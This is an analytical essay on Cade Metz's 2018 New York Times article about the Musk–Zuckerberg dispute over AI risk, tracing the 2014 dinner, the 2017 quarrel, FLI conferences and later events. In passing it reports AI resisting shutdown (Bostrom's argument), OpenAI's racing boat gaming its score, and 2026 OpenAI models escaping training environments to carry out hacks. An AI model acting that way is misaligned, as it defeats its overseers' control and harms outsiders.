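# Cade Metz's 2018 New York Times article on the Musk–Zuckerberg dispute over AI risk

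## What the article reports and on what evidence

*Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, by the technology correspondent Cade Metz, appeared in the New York Times on 9 June 2018. It describes a disagreement over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could one day endanger humanity. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla, had been warning since 2014 that it could. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, thought Musk was an alarmist. Metz opened with a previously unreported dinner in November 2014 and used the two men's quarrel to explain a wider division in Silicon Valley.

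A version of the article ran in the next day's Sunday paper on the front page of the business section (BU1), under the shorter headline "Moguls and Killer Robots". Metz reported from San Francisco, and Jack Nicas, also of the Times, contributed reporting from Palm Springs, California. Business Standard, an Indian daily, reprinted the article.

### Superintelligence, existential risk and the two labs

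Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed about "superintelligence", which did not exist in 2018. Metz uses the term to mean AI that can outthink humans in general, not only perform narrow tasks such as driving. He concedes that it "still feels like science fiction".

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, did much to popularize the idea. Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in an August 2014 tweet, in which he also called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bostrom begins by observing that humans dominate other animals because of what human brains can do, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Humanity's fate might likewise depend on a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence. As Brundage (2015) explains in a review for the journal *Futures*, Bostrom first surveys the paths to such a machine and then asks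 what would happen by default. He argues that catastrophe is a plausible default, because a very capable system would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown in pursuit of almost any goal. He sees one advantage for humans, who move first and can choose the conditions under which the first such system starts out.

Bostrom is worried about an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A conventional world war, however horrible, does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. The lack of a second chance after an existential catastrophe helps explain why someone who expects superintelligence to be decades away might still want work on the danger to begin early.

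Metz reduces Musk's fear to the thought that machines smarter than humans "could turn against us", and refers readers to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This is cruder than Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on machines being hostile, just as people endanger gorillas without wishing them any harm.

Two corporate laboratories recur in the story. Facebook founded its AI lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, programs that learn skills by analysing large amounts of data. DeepMind is a London lab that Demis Hassabis and two colleagues started in 2010, hoping to build a machine that could do anything the brain can do. Google and Facebook both tried to buy it. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board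 oversee its most advanced work. Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but would not agree to the conditions, and they sold to Google, which had offered $650 million.

Readers in June 2018 had reasons to be receptive. In April, Zuckerberg had answered questions from members of Congress for two days about data privacy and Facebook's role in spreading misinformation before the 2016 election, and in May he faced similar questions in Europe. At Google, more than 4,000 employees had signed a petition against a $9 million AI contract with the Pentagon, and the week before the article appeared, executives said they would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Neither episode involved superintelligence, but Metz connects them to it through the idea of unintended consequences, since an industry that had failed to foresee what social networks would do might fail again with AI. This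 is a reason to pay attention, but it isn't evidence about what superintelligence would do.

### From the dinner to the conclusion

Metz begins with a dinner at Zuckerberg's home in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014, where the Facebook side tried and failed to persuade Musk that he was wrong. He then moves to January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with existential risks, gathered leading AI researchers in private at the Asilomar Hotel on the Californian coast. Musk sat on a panel there about superintelligence. Metz titles this part "The Imperfect Messenger", and much of it is about Musk's inconsistencies. Musk had given money to FLI and helped to found OpenAI, a lab that was meant to build superintelligence safely. Yet a few weeks after the dinner he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on self-driving cars at Tesla. By 2018 he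 was scolding the news media for ignoring the deaths that autonomous driving could prevent.

Metz gives two examples as evidence that AI can surprise the people who know it best. In January 2016 DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that had beaten a professional at the board game Go. Even top researchers had expected that to take another decade, and two weeks earlier LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. At OpenAI, researchers had trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game, which it did while spinning in circles and ramming other boats. Metz treats the boat as a case of unpredictability, but it also illustrates Bostrom's worry on a small scale, because the system was optimizing the goal its makers had specified rather than the one they intended.

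The article then moves to a March 2018 conference in Palm Springs hosted by Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, where the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the podcaster Sam Harris argued over whether the danger was real. Metz ends with Musk and Zuckerberg, who had traded insults in public in July 2017, and with Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress, in which he acknowledged that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

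Metz concludes that the executives and scientists who mock Musk "seem to be moving toward his point of view". His evidence is weak. He cites a Google group studying flaws that fool computers into seeing things that are not there, and researchers warning that AI would soon produce images and video too realistic to trust. Both concern software that existed or nearly existed, and a person who found talk of superintelligence absurd could worry about either.

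Metz also mentions that DeepMind and OpenAI now had groups working on AI safety, meaning research to keep AI systems, including very capable ones, doing what people intend. But these two labs are poor examples of opinion moving towards Musk's. He had co-founded OpenAI with safety as part of its stated purpose. Metz and colleagues later reported that Hassabis suggested to Musk around 2012 that superintelligent machines might follow humans to Mars and destroy them there, a danger Musk had not thought about. Hassabis, who gets the last word in the 2018 article, calls both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. Metz had good grounds only for the weaker claim that worrying about AI had become respectable.

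### Who told Metz what

LeCun is the only witness to the dinner whom Metz names, and he supplied the only words quoted from it, Musk's "I genuinely believe this is dangerous". Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would talk in detail about the evening. Metz gives no source for the date, the guest list (Musk, Zuckerberg, two researchers from Facebook's AI lab and two other Facebook executives) or the later telephone call, though LeCun is the obvious source for the call. LeCun worked for Zuckerberg and had argued against Musk that night, so the account comes mainly from one side, three and a half years after the event. The gist of the quotation is easy to believe because Musk was saying much the same in public at the time, but the exact wording depends on LeCun's memory.

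The account of the Palm Springs debate is better supported. Metz quotes both speakers from a recording the Times obtained, and Nicas attended the conference and took the article's photograph there. However, the event was private, and the Times chose which quotations to print. Metz also quotes Musk at the Asilomar panel and describes the laughter in the room, but he cites no source for that account.

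The 2017 quarrel is the easiest part to check because Zuckerberg made his remarks in a live Facebook video and Musk answered on Twitter. Musk's 2014 warning, Zuckerberg's testimony and the Tesla earnings call where Musk criticised the press were also public.

Metz also quotes researchers. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told him that the systems being built were very powerful and that "we cannot understand their impact". Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said that people could now discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Dafoe was well placed to notice such a change but was hardly a neutral observer, because Bostrom had founded the institute and still ran it. Metz does not mention this connection.

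The article's weakest claims are about what researchers in general believed. Metz writes that "many researchers" saw the self-learning technology behind AlphaGo as a path to superintelligence, but he names only the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI. For the opposing view, he quotes Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who told the Palm Springs audience that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Etzioni was arguing for his own position, and Metz cites no survey that would show whether he was right.

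### "Killer robots"

The phrase "killer robots" in the headline usually refers to weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. FLI used it this way in a podcast the month after the article, *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, reported that Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman were among 116 roboticists and AI researchers who signed a letter asking the United Nations for strict oversight of such weapons. A reader who knew of that letter could reasonably have expected the article to be about weapons.

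Metz does not mention the letter, and nothing he reports suggests that Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed about weapons. The words "killer robots" occur only in the headlines. However, the phrase was already being used more loosely. A year earlier, the Guardian had used it in the headline of its report on the same quarrel, *Killer robots?* (Solon, 2017). Musk himself had encouraged the image the same month, when he told a meeting of American governors that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street, killing people" (quoted in Cosmic Log's *Zuck and Musk trade zingers over AI fears*).

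Metz brings actual weapons into the article through the Google petition against a Pentagon contract. The contract was for Project Maven, which he does not name. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the project used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of choosing targets. Metz adds that a new breed of autonomous weapons "can't be far away". Critics of such a contract worry about how people would use AI that works as intended, whereas Musk feared AI that escapes human intentions altogether. A person can hold one worry without the other, and they call for different remedies. A company can refuse a contract, but that does nothing to make a superintelligent machine controllable.

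After the Maven protest, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. Nolan reports that in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but experts consider this language unenforceable. In October 2026 the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she did not resign over speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

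### Whether there was a feud

Daniel Berninger, the founder of a telecommunications group, objected to the other half of the headline two days after publication. Writing on 11 June 2018 on Interesting People, an e-mail list run by the computer scientist Dave Farber, he said the Times "pretends" the two men stand for the two sides of the AI debate. In his view, both preached the same "Singularity", the point at which computers surpass humans, whether as a promise or as a threat, and the only superintelligence in the article was their ability to sell stock. He thought the real debate was over whether the Singularity would ever happen. He was sure it would not, arguing that more processing power does not bring symbols to life and that evolution "does not turn rocks into birds".

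David Orban replied the same day that evolution had done exactly that, starting with only rocks and taking four billion years. He added that if the worriers were wrong, everyone could rejoice, and if they were right, helping them "may save the human race". His reply addresses Berninger's doubts about machine intelligence but not his complaint about the feud.

Metz's article only partly supports Berninger's objection, which depends on both men expecting superintelligence. The article makes clear that Musk expected it, but Zuckerberg, as Metz quotes him, takes no position on whether machines will surpass people. He says that he is optimistic, that he does not understand those who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that their warnings are "pretty irresponsible". In Metz's paraphrase, he also thought panic so early in AI's development could threaten benefits such as self-driving cars and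 better health care. Even if both men did expect superintelligence, they could still have disagreed about how dangerous it would be and whether it was time to sound the alarm.

Berninger was right, though, that the dispute between Musk and Zuckerberg is not the whole debate. Brooks told Harris in Palm Springs that the danger was "something you have made up", and Etzioni thought current systems were too limited to justify the worry. They disagreed with Harris about whether superintelligence deserved serious attention at all, which is close to what Berninger called the real question. Metz puts both disputes under one headline, so a reader could easily conclude that Brooks and Etzioni were simply on Zuckerberg's side.

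Metz generally writes about AI through the people involved, as he does here with Musk and Zuckerberg. In the podcast conversation behind Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, he stressed that one cannot understand AI without understanding the people who created it. His book *Genius Makers* (2021) draws on hundreds of interviews to follow Geoffrey Hinton, Hassabis and other researchers as their ideas moved into Google, Facebook and the rest of the industry. In December 2023, Metz and colleagues published a history in the New York Times after speaking with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. It opens with a different quarrel, between Musk and Larry Page of Google.

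## The 2014 dinner and the 2017 public quarrel

### Musk's warnings of 2014

When Musk went to dinner at Zuckerberg's house in November 2014, he had been warning about AI in public for five months. He started half in jest, in a CNBC interview on 17 June about why he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, quotes him saying he wasn't after a return and liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on". Musk mentioned the *Terminator* films and said "there are some scary outcomes", a comment Fortune (2017) later repeated. He also quoted Monty Python's line "Nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition".

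The tweet comparing AI with nuclear weapons followed on the night of 2 August, California time. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduces it with a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but said this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Like Bostrom's argument, the comparison does not assume hostile machines. It implies that humanity's role would be over once it had brought superintelligence into being.

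By October Musk was explaining how AI could become dangerous. He told an audience that nobody realised how quickly it was advancing, and Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, quotes the two conditions that worried him. One was "recursive self-improvement", in which a machine redesigns itself to be more capable, then uses that ability to redesign itself again. The other was a "utility function", the quantity the machine tries to maximise, that happened to be bad for people. His example was a program designed only to get rid of spam that works out that the surest way is to get rid of humans.

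The best-known warning came on 24 October at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Musk compared AI developers to the man in the story who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. This comparison spread much more widely than the hedges in his remarks. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had spoken "in no uncertain terms", but the fuller wording given by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk whose advisory board Musk had joined, is heavily qualified. Musk said that if he "had to guess" at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI, and that he was "increasingly inclined" to want regulators to oversee the field, "maybe" both nationally and internationally.

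### The dinner

Less than four weeks later, on 19 November, Musk had dinner with Zuckerberg. Metz presents the invitation as Zuckerberg's response to the public warnings. That motive is plausible, but it may be LeCun's or Metz's interpretation.

Musk was the only guest from outside Facebook. The others at the dinner were Zuckerberg, LeCun, another researcher from the AI lab and two executives. LeCun and the other researcher knew far more than Musk did about how AI systems worked at the time.

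Metz reports none of the arguments the Facebook side used to try to change Musk's mind, and none of Musk's replies. Musk had set out his thinking in October and very likely repeated some of it at dinner. Zuckerberg's nearest public statement dates from July 2017, when he talked about safer cars and better medical diagnosis. He may have said the same in 2014, but a statement made nearly three years later is weak evidence of that.

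Musk also gave some evidence that such a conversation took place. In 2017, nearly a year before the article, he began a tweet mocking Zuckerberg with "I've talked to Mark about this." He gave no date or place and could have meant another occasion, so the tweet supports LeCun's account only in outline. It does fit the ending LeCun described, with Musk unmoved and thinking no better of Zuckerberg's grasp of the subject.

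### The phone call to LeCun

A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun looking for researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Metz offers the call as an example of Musk's "complicated" history with AI. He adds that Tesla's autonomous technology was in use during two fatal crashes, one in Florida in May 2016 and one in March 2018. He calls Musk's later complaint about press coverage of self-driving cars "a remarkable stance" for a man who had repeatedly warned that AI endangered humanity.

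Musk could work on self-driving cars and still fear AI, just as a biologist can work on vaccines and still fear engineered viruses. Driving is Metz's own example of a narrow task. A program that can only drive and cannot redesign itself meets neither of the conditions Musk had set out in October 2014.

The spam filter in Musk's story is not a counterexample, because only its goal is narrow. It is dangerous because its abilities are broad enough to let it kill everyone. No car on sale in 2014 had abilities like these.

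A better case against Musk concerns the researchers he was asking for. People who are good at training neural networks to recognise pedestrians can use much the same skills on more general systems, and a rich company that competes for them helps the whole field grow. Someone who believed AI was advancing too fast to be safe therefore had a reason not to compete for them. That reason was weak in Tesla's case, because Google and Facebook were already bidding for the same people and one more employer would have changed little. It became much stronger later, when Musk's companies began working on general AI.

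The crashes show that a driving system can kill people by failing at its task, which is a different danger from the one Musk feared, that machines would do harm by succeeding at theirs. Two deaths are too few to show whether autonomous driving saves lives overall. That depends on how often such cars crash compared with human drivers over the same distance on similar roads.

### July 2017

Musk returned to the subject of regulation in a speech to the National Governors Association in July 2017. He called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", asked the government to regulate it, and complained that people were slow to react because the danger seemed "so ethereal". Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'*, correctly wrote on 25 July that the speech had happened that month, but the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over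 the future of artificial intelligence* dates it to June.

He also gave the governors a hypothetical similar to one he had used in a Werner Herzog documentary. In the Herzog version, a hedge fund tells its AI only to maximise the value of the portfolio. The AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in arms manufacturers and starts a war. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, summarises this as a warning about AI "used unethically". That misses Musk's point, because the fund's owners ask only for a profit. OpenAI's researchers had the same problem on a smaller scale with their racing boat.

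On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg was smoking meat in his backyard and taking questions on Facebook Live when a viewer asked him to respond to Musk. He said he had "pretty strong opinions on this" and called the doomsday warnings "pretty irresponsible". He said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against cars that would not crash and against better diagnosis for the sick, and that he did not see how people could do that "in good conscience". Vanian points out that Zuckerberg did not single Musk out. But the question was about Musk, so Metz is fair in treating the remark as a description of Musk's views.

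Lui also reports a part of Zuckerberg's answer that is not in the article. Zuckerberg said people can use technology for good or bad, and that "you need to be careful about how you build it". He therefore thought AI's safety depended on how people built and used it.

Musk replied early on Tuesday 25 July to a Twitter user who had shared a news story about the broadcast. He said he had talked to Zuckerberg and wrote, "His understanding of the subject is limited." *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) said that day that the debate had "turned personal".

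That evening Zuckerberg published a post about what deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, could do for health care and self-driving cars. He did not mention Musk, but he said that a paper from Facebook's AI lab had won an award at a top computer vision conference. Vanian took this as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited after all. If it was, it was a poor answer, because nobody had denied that Facebook employed good researchers, and a prize for computer vision is no evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

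### Where the two arguments conflict

Neither man set out his argument in full, but both arguments are easy to reconstruct. Musk started from the claim that AI could harm a whole civilization and that such harm would be permanent. He told the governors that regulators usually act only after something has gone badly wrong. This is tolerable with most products, because the survivors can learn from the disaster. But nobody could apply the lessons of a permanent disaster, so oversight has to begin before the danger is visible.

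Zuckerberg argued that AI would soon prevent many road deaths and catch diseases earlier. Frightening people about it could delay those benefits, and people would die as a result. His conclusion that the warnings were irresponsible also depended on the premise that a catastrophe was too unlikely or too distant to be worth the delay. He did not defend that premise on Facebook Live, where he said that he did not understand the people who believed otherwise.

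Much of what the two men said is compatible. Musk agreed that AI would make driving safer and was using that claim to sell cars. AIwire (2017) noted that he had predicted job losses from self-driving vehicles but was not known to object to medical advances from AI. He was asking for oversight, so "arguing against AI" was a poor description of his position. Zuckerberg accepted that developers should be careful.

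Musk and Zuckerberg did disagree about whether warning the public did more good than harm. Musk thought that governments would not act in time unless people were worried. Zuckerberg thought that the worry itself was doing damage, and he had a point about the way Musk expressed it. Someone who hears about killer robots and summoned demons may not distinguish between a self-improving superintelligence and a program that reads X-rays, and a frightened legislature might restrict both. This is an argument for more careful warnings, but it would justify silence only if the danger were negligible, which Zuckerberg had not shown.

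Musk's argument also had a gap, because irreversible harm is a reason to act early only if people know what to do. In 2017 nobody could say what a regulator should inspect in a system that did not exist. His tweet that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited did not strengthen the argument, and specialists could say the same about Musk. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, told Wired that many researchers had tried to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers, and that "none of it has made a dent".

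Some journalists rejected both positions. Annalee Newitz of Ars Technica argued that the two men were missing the point and that AI means different things to different people. Zuckerberg's examples support this criticism, since he was talking about software that recognises tumours and pedestrians, while Musk was talking about machines that might outthink everyone. In Slate, Nick Thieme wrote that both men were wrong about AI, or right for the wrong reasons. According to AIwire, Thieme also placed Musk in an extreme anti-AI camp, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's running Tesla.

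IT Business Edge's *Rise of the Machines Likely Will Conclude with Victory of the Machines* objected that Newitz's argument evaded the main issue, because people were racing to release technology that would soon operate without their understanding it. The objection is partly right, because clarifying what "AI" means removes the false dispute about cars and diagnosis but leaves open whether the more powerful kind of AI is coming and what anyone should do about it.

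Nine months later, in April 2018, Zuckerberg told Congress that people did not really understand how many of Facebook's AI systems made decisions, and he called this "a very central question" for the next decade and beyond. He also proposed relying on AI to fix the problems that had brought him there. Metz places the admission close to his claim that the industry was moving towards Musk. Zuckerberg conceded a point that Musk's side relies on, because people who cannot explain a system's decisions will find it harder to predict what it does in a new situation. However, these systems sorted posts and flagged content, and a person could find them opaque and still think superintelligence is a fantasy. Zuckerberg gave no sign of having changed his mind about doomsday scenarios.

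### The three men in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Zuckerberg had come to expect superintelligence, which Berninger had assumed too early. That June he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs (Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta in 2021) and hired Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old entrepreneur, as chief AI officer. In July he published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, saying that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta's own systems had begun to improve themselves. He accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety problems.

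Zuckerberg spent accordingly. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race* says some companies were e-mailing multimillion-dollar offers to AI specialists without interviewing them. Slashdot reported in December 2025 that Wang's team at Meta worked in a separate space next to Zuckerberg's office and clashed with older executives, who wanted it to improve the company's feeds and advertising, which Wang resisted.

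LeCun did not follow him. In June 2023, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he told an audience in Paris that it was "preposterous" to worry about AI as an existential risk. Fortune (2023) also reported his prediction that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would be a passing fad. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would instead develop systems that learn how the physical world behaves. His prediction looks wrong so far, since the leading labs were still building their best systems on language models in late 2026. That does not show that he was wrong about existential risk, but his reassurance rested partly on the limits of those models and has become less convincing as they have improved.

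Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023. The charge of inconsistency was weak against Tesla but is much stronger against xAI. In the conversation published by Wharton, Metz calls it a "brain-stretching paradox" that people who warn about AI race to build it because they believe only they can do so safely. He sees ambition and ego behind the rivalry.

The disagreement resurfaced publicly in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI lab Anthropic, called for a slowdown in the development of powerful AI. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic a few days earlier, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei wanted companies and governments to coordinate, including with China, and labs to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Musk reposted Amodei's essay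 with the words "Dario is right".

Musk had since moved away from one point in his speech to the governors. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes a summer 2026 interview in which he doubted that government officials without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model was fit for release. He suggested giving competitors "a week or two" to test each other's new models, because they would have an incentive to keep one another honest. This fills some of the gap in his 2017 argument, since rivals would at least know what to look for. But they would also have an incentive to exaggerate faults and delay a competing product, so somebody would still have to judge their complaints.

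Musk was not slowing down himself. On 15 September, Fortune ran a story about him living in an Airstream trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. He could sincerely want every company to slow down and still refuse to go first, because a company that slows down alone may only give the lead to a less careful rival. But an owner who cared only about winning would behave the same way, at least until there was an agreement to slow down.

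Zuckerberg attacked this weakness the same day in a post on X. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes his view that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely and can take its own steps to do so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports his reasoning that customers will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so labs that want customers will make their models more obedient. He added that companies face "significant liability" for harm.

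The argument works well for faults that customers notice. It works less well when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did that summer when OpenAI models escaped their training environments and carried out the hacks that Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions. Liability gives companies a reason to care about outsiders too, but courts award damages after the event. That would be too late for a catastrophe people could not recover from, and Musk had made the same point about reactive regulation to the governors in 2017.

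Zuckerberg also wrote that the key to a good future was "the right balance of power". Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column about what Zuckerberg misunderstands, compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television series. In the series, one family rules through a near-monopoly on dragons until the family splits and both sides have them. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The comparison shows a problem for Zuckerberg, which is that spreading a dangerous technology around can prevent one owner from dominating without making the technology easier to control.

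In his most striking concession, Zuckerberg wrote that spending most of a lab's computing power on serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement" was one of the best ways to develop AI safely. Musk had named recursive self-improvement as the danger in October 2014, six weeks before the dinner. Zuckerberg now agreed that a race towards it was unsafe, but he wanted each company to decide for itself whether to join one.

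## Musk's money, the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, and OpenAI

Metz covers Musk's 2015 gift of $10 million to FLI in one clause. He does not mention the conference that led to it, where Musk met many of the leading people in AI six weeks after the dinner at Zuckerberg's house. Many prominent researchers had publicly asked for work on AI safety by January 2015. Because Metz omits the conference, a reader may wrongly think that Musk was alone in his concern and that scientists were only beginning to take him seriously in 2018.

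### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the media out and applied Chatham House rules so that nobody would share a participant's statements without permission. Most speakers later posted their talks, but the programme doesn't link to any slides from Musk, and there is no public record of what he said.

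He spoke on the Sunday afternoon, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in ability that might follow from a machine's recursive self-improvement. The other speakers were Bostrom, Bart Selman and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of FLI. They were to discuss whether people could contain such a machine and what they could do now to make a good outcome more likely.

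Selman, the Cornell computer scientist whom Metz quotes, sat on the scientific organising committees for this conference and the one at Asilomar two years later. Metz mentions neither this nor Dafoe's connection to Bostrom.

DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were on the committee too, and all three attended. So did Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google.

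The Future of Life Institute's list of participants, *The Future of AI* (2015), does not include LeCun, and neither does the caption to the group photograph. The list is incomplete, since it also omits Sam Harris, whom the caption names, but LeCun probably wasn't there. His absence would be weak evidence about his views, since people miss conferences in the first days of January for many reasons.

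The meeting produced a paper on research priorities and an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists DeepMind's founders and AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among the signatories, but does not name the people from Facebook. They supported safety research about two months after their colleagues had tried to talk Musk out of his fears.

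Someone who thinks Musk exaggerates can still want AI to be reliable, and the letter was broad enough for both camps to sign. Musk took the letter as support. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said when he announced his gift, adding that he agreed with them. But saying AI safety is important is a much weaker claim than saying AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

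The letter would have been better evidence for Metz's conclusion than the examples he chose. Judging by the letter, the shift he noticed in 2018 had begun at least three years earlier. It was a shift towards safety research, which people can do without accepting Musk's forecasts.

### What the $10 million paid for

CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January and said that most of it would go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. At the end of March, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads FLI, reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million (Tegmark 2015, *AI grant results*). Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winning teams, about one in eight of the applicants, which would share about $7 million over up to three years.

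Musk had capped his share of that $7 million first round at $6 million and required FLI to spend it at $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, added $1.186 million because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. FLI held back the other $4 million of Musk's pledge for whichever areas proved most promising.

Three of the grants went to projects on how an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do. This might have helped with OpenAI's racing boat, since a system that inferred its goal by watching people race would have had less reason to chase points. The method is difficult because people often act against their own wishes, so the system would have to tell their mistakes from their preferences.

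Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions to humans, the problem Zuckerberg raised before Congress in 2018. Heather Roff received one to study how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control", so a small part of Musk's programme did concern literal killer robots.

Only one of the projects Kumar describes, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was explicitly about superintelligence. Most of the others would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, which helps explain why researchers who doubted Musk could support the programme. Tegmark wanted to separate the programme from science fiction. A new *Terminator* film opened that week, and he said the trouble with the *Terminator* scenario was "that it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Yet Musk and Metz both used those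 films to illustrate the danger.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the programme overall, but it found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's information had led it to expect. FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had put off some strong teams at leading institutions, and that this was partly why the winning projects included little work on deep learning. In hindsight, the shortage of deep learning work looks like the most serious weakness, because AlphaGo and today's language models are both based on deep learning. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy review the applications.

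The sums were also small by the industry's standards. Metz and colleagues report that Google had won an auction for Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students, including Sutskever, with a bid of $44 million, more than four times Musk's entire pledge. Metz may well be right that few of those who warned about AI had spent as much on the problem as Musk, but that is mostly because everyone was spending so little.

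### The Asilomar conference

FLI's second conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop where the grant winners discussed their progress. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) contains the conference programme, which supports the outline of Metz's account. The panel on superintelligence met on Saturday 7 January, the second full day, and had nine members: Musk, Bostrom, Hassabis, Russell, Selman, Tallinn, Harris, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers.

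Metz names LeCun and Etzioni among the "heavy hitters" in the room, but neither was on the superintelligence panel. Both had sat on a different panel that morning, about how and when anyone might create human-level AI. Only four of the nine people on the superintelligence panel worked in AI, and several of the others were there because they had written about the danger or paid for work on it. Their agreement that superintelligence is possible is therefore weak evidence of opinion in the field. It is also a modest claim, since a person could think superintelligence possible and still expect it to take centuries.

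In Metz's telling, each panelist answered "Yes" to that question until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No" and got a knowing laugh. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* places the joke slightly later. There, all nine agreed that superintelligence was possible, and Musk joked when the chairman, Tegmark, asked whether it would actually happen. Bostrom answered "probably". Both accounts treat Musk's answer as a joke, so the difference is minor, though the second question is harder to say yes to.

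Musk's other remark is easier to misread because on its own it sounds like a threat. Metz quotes him as saying "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending", straight after explaining that Musk considered superintelligence very dangerous. Big Think also quotes the remark, and follows it with Musk's question about what kind of world people would like to live in once digital superintelligence exists. He seems to have meant that superintelligence will come unless some disaster ends civilisation first, a point Harris also made on the panel.

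Metz then moves to Neuralink, the company Musk unveiled a few months later to connect brains with computers. He reports that Musk, when asked how society could best live alongside superintelligence, said people needed a direct link between their brains and their machines. According to Big Think, Musk's reasoning was that people with phones and computers were already cyborgs of a sort, but information passed between them and their devices too slowly.

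The other half of his answer was the "democratization of AI", meaning that anyone who wanted its powers could have them, because a small group that kept them to itself could become dictators. He cited the historian Lord Acton's idea of freedom as the distribution of power. Metz leaves this out, although it explains much more about OpenAI than the brain implants do.

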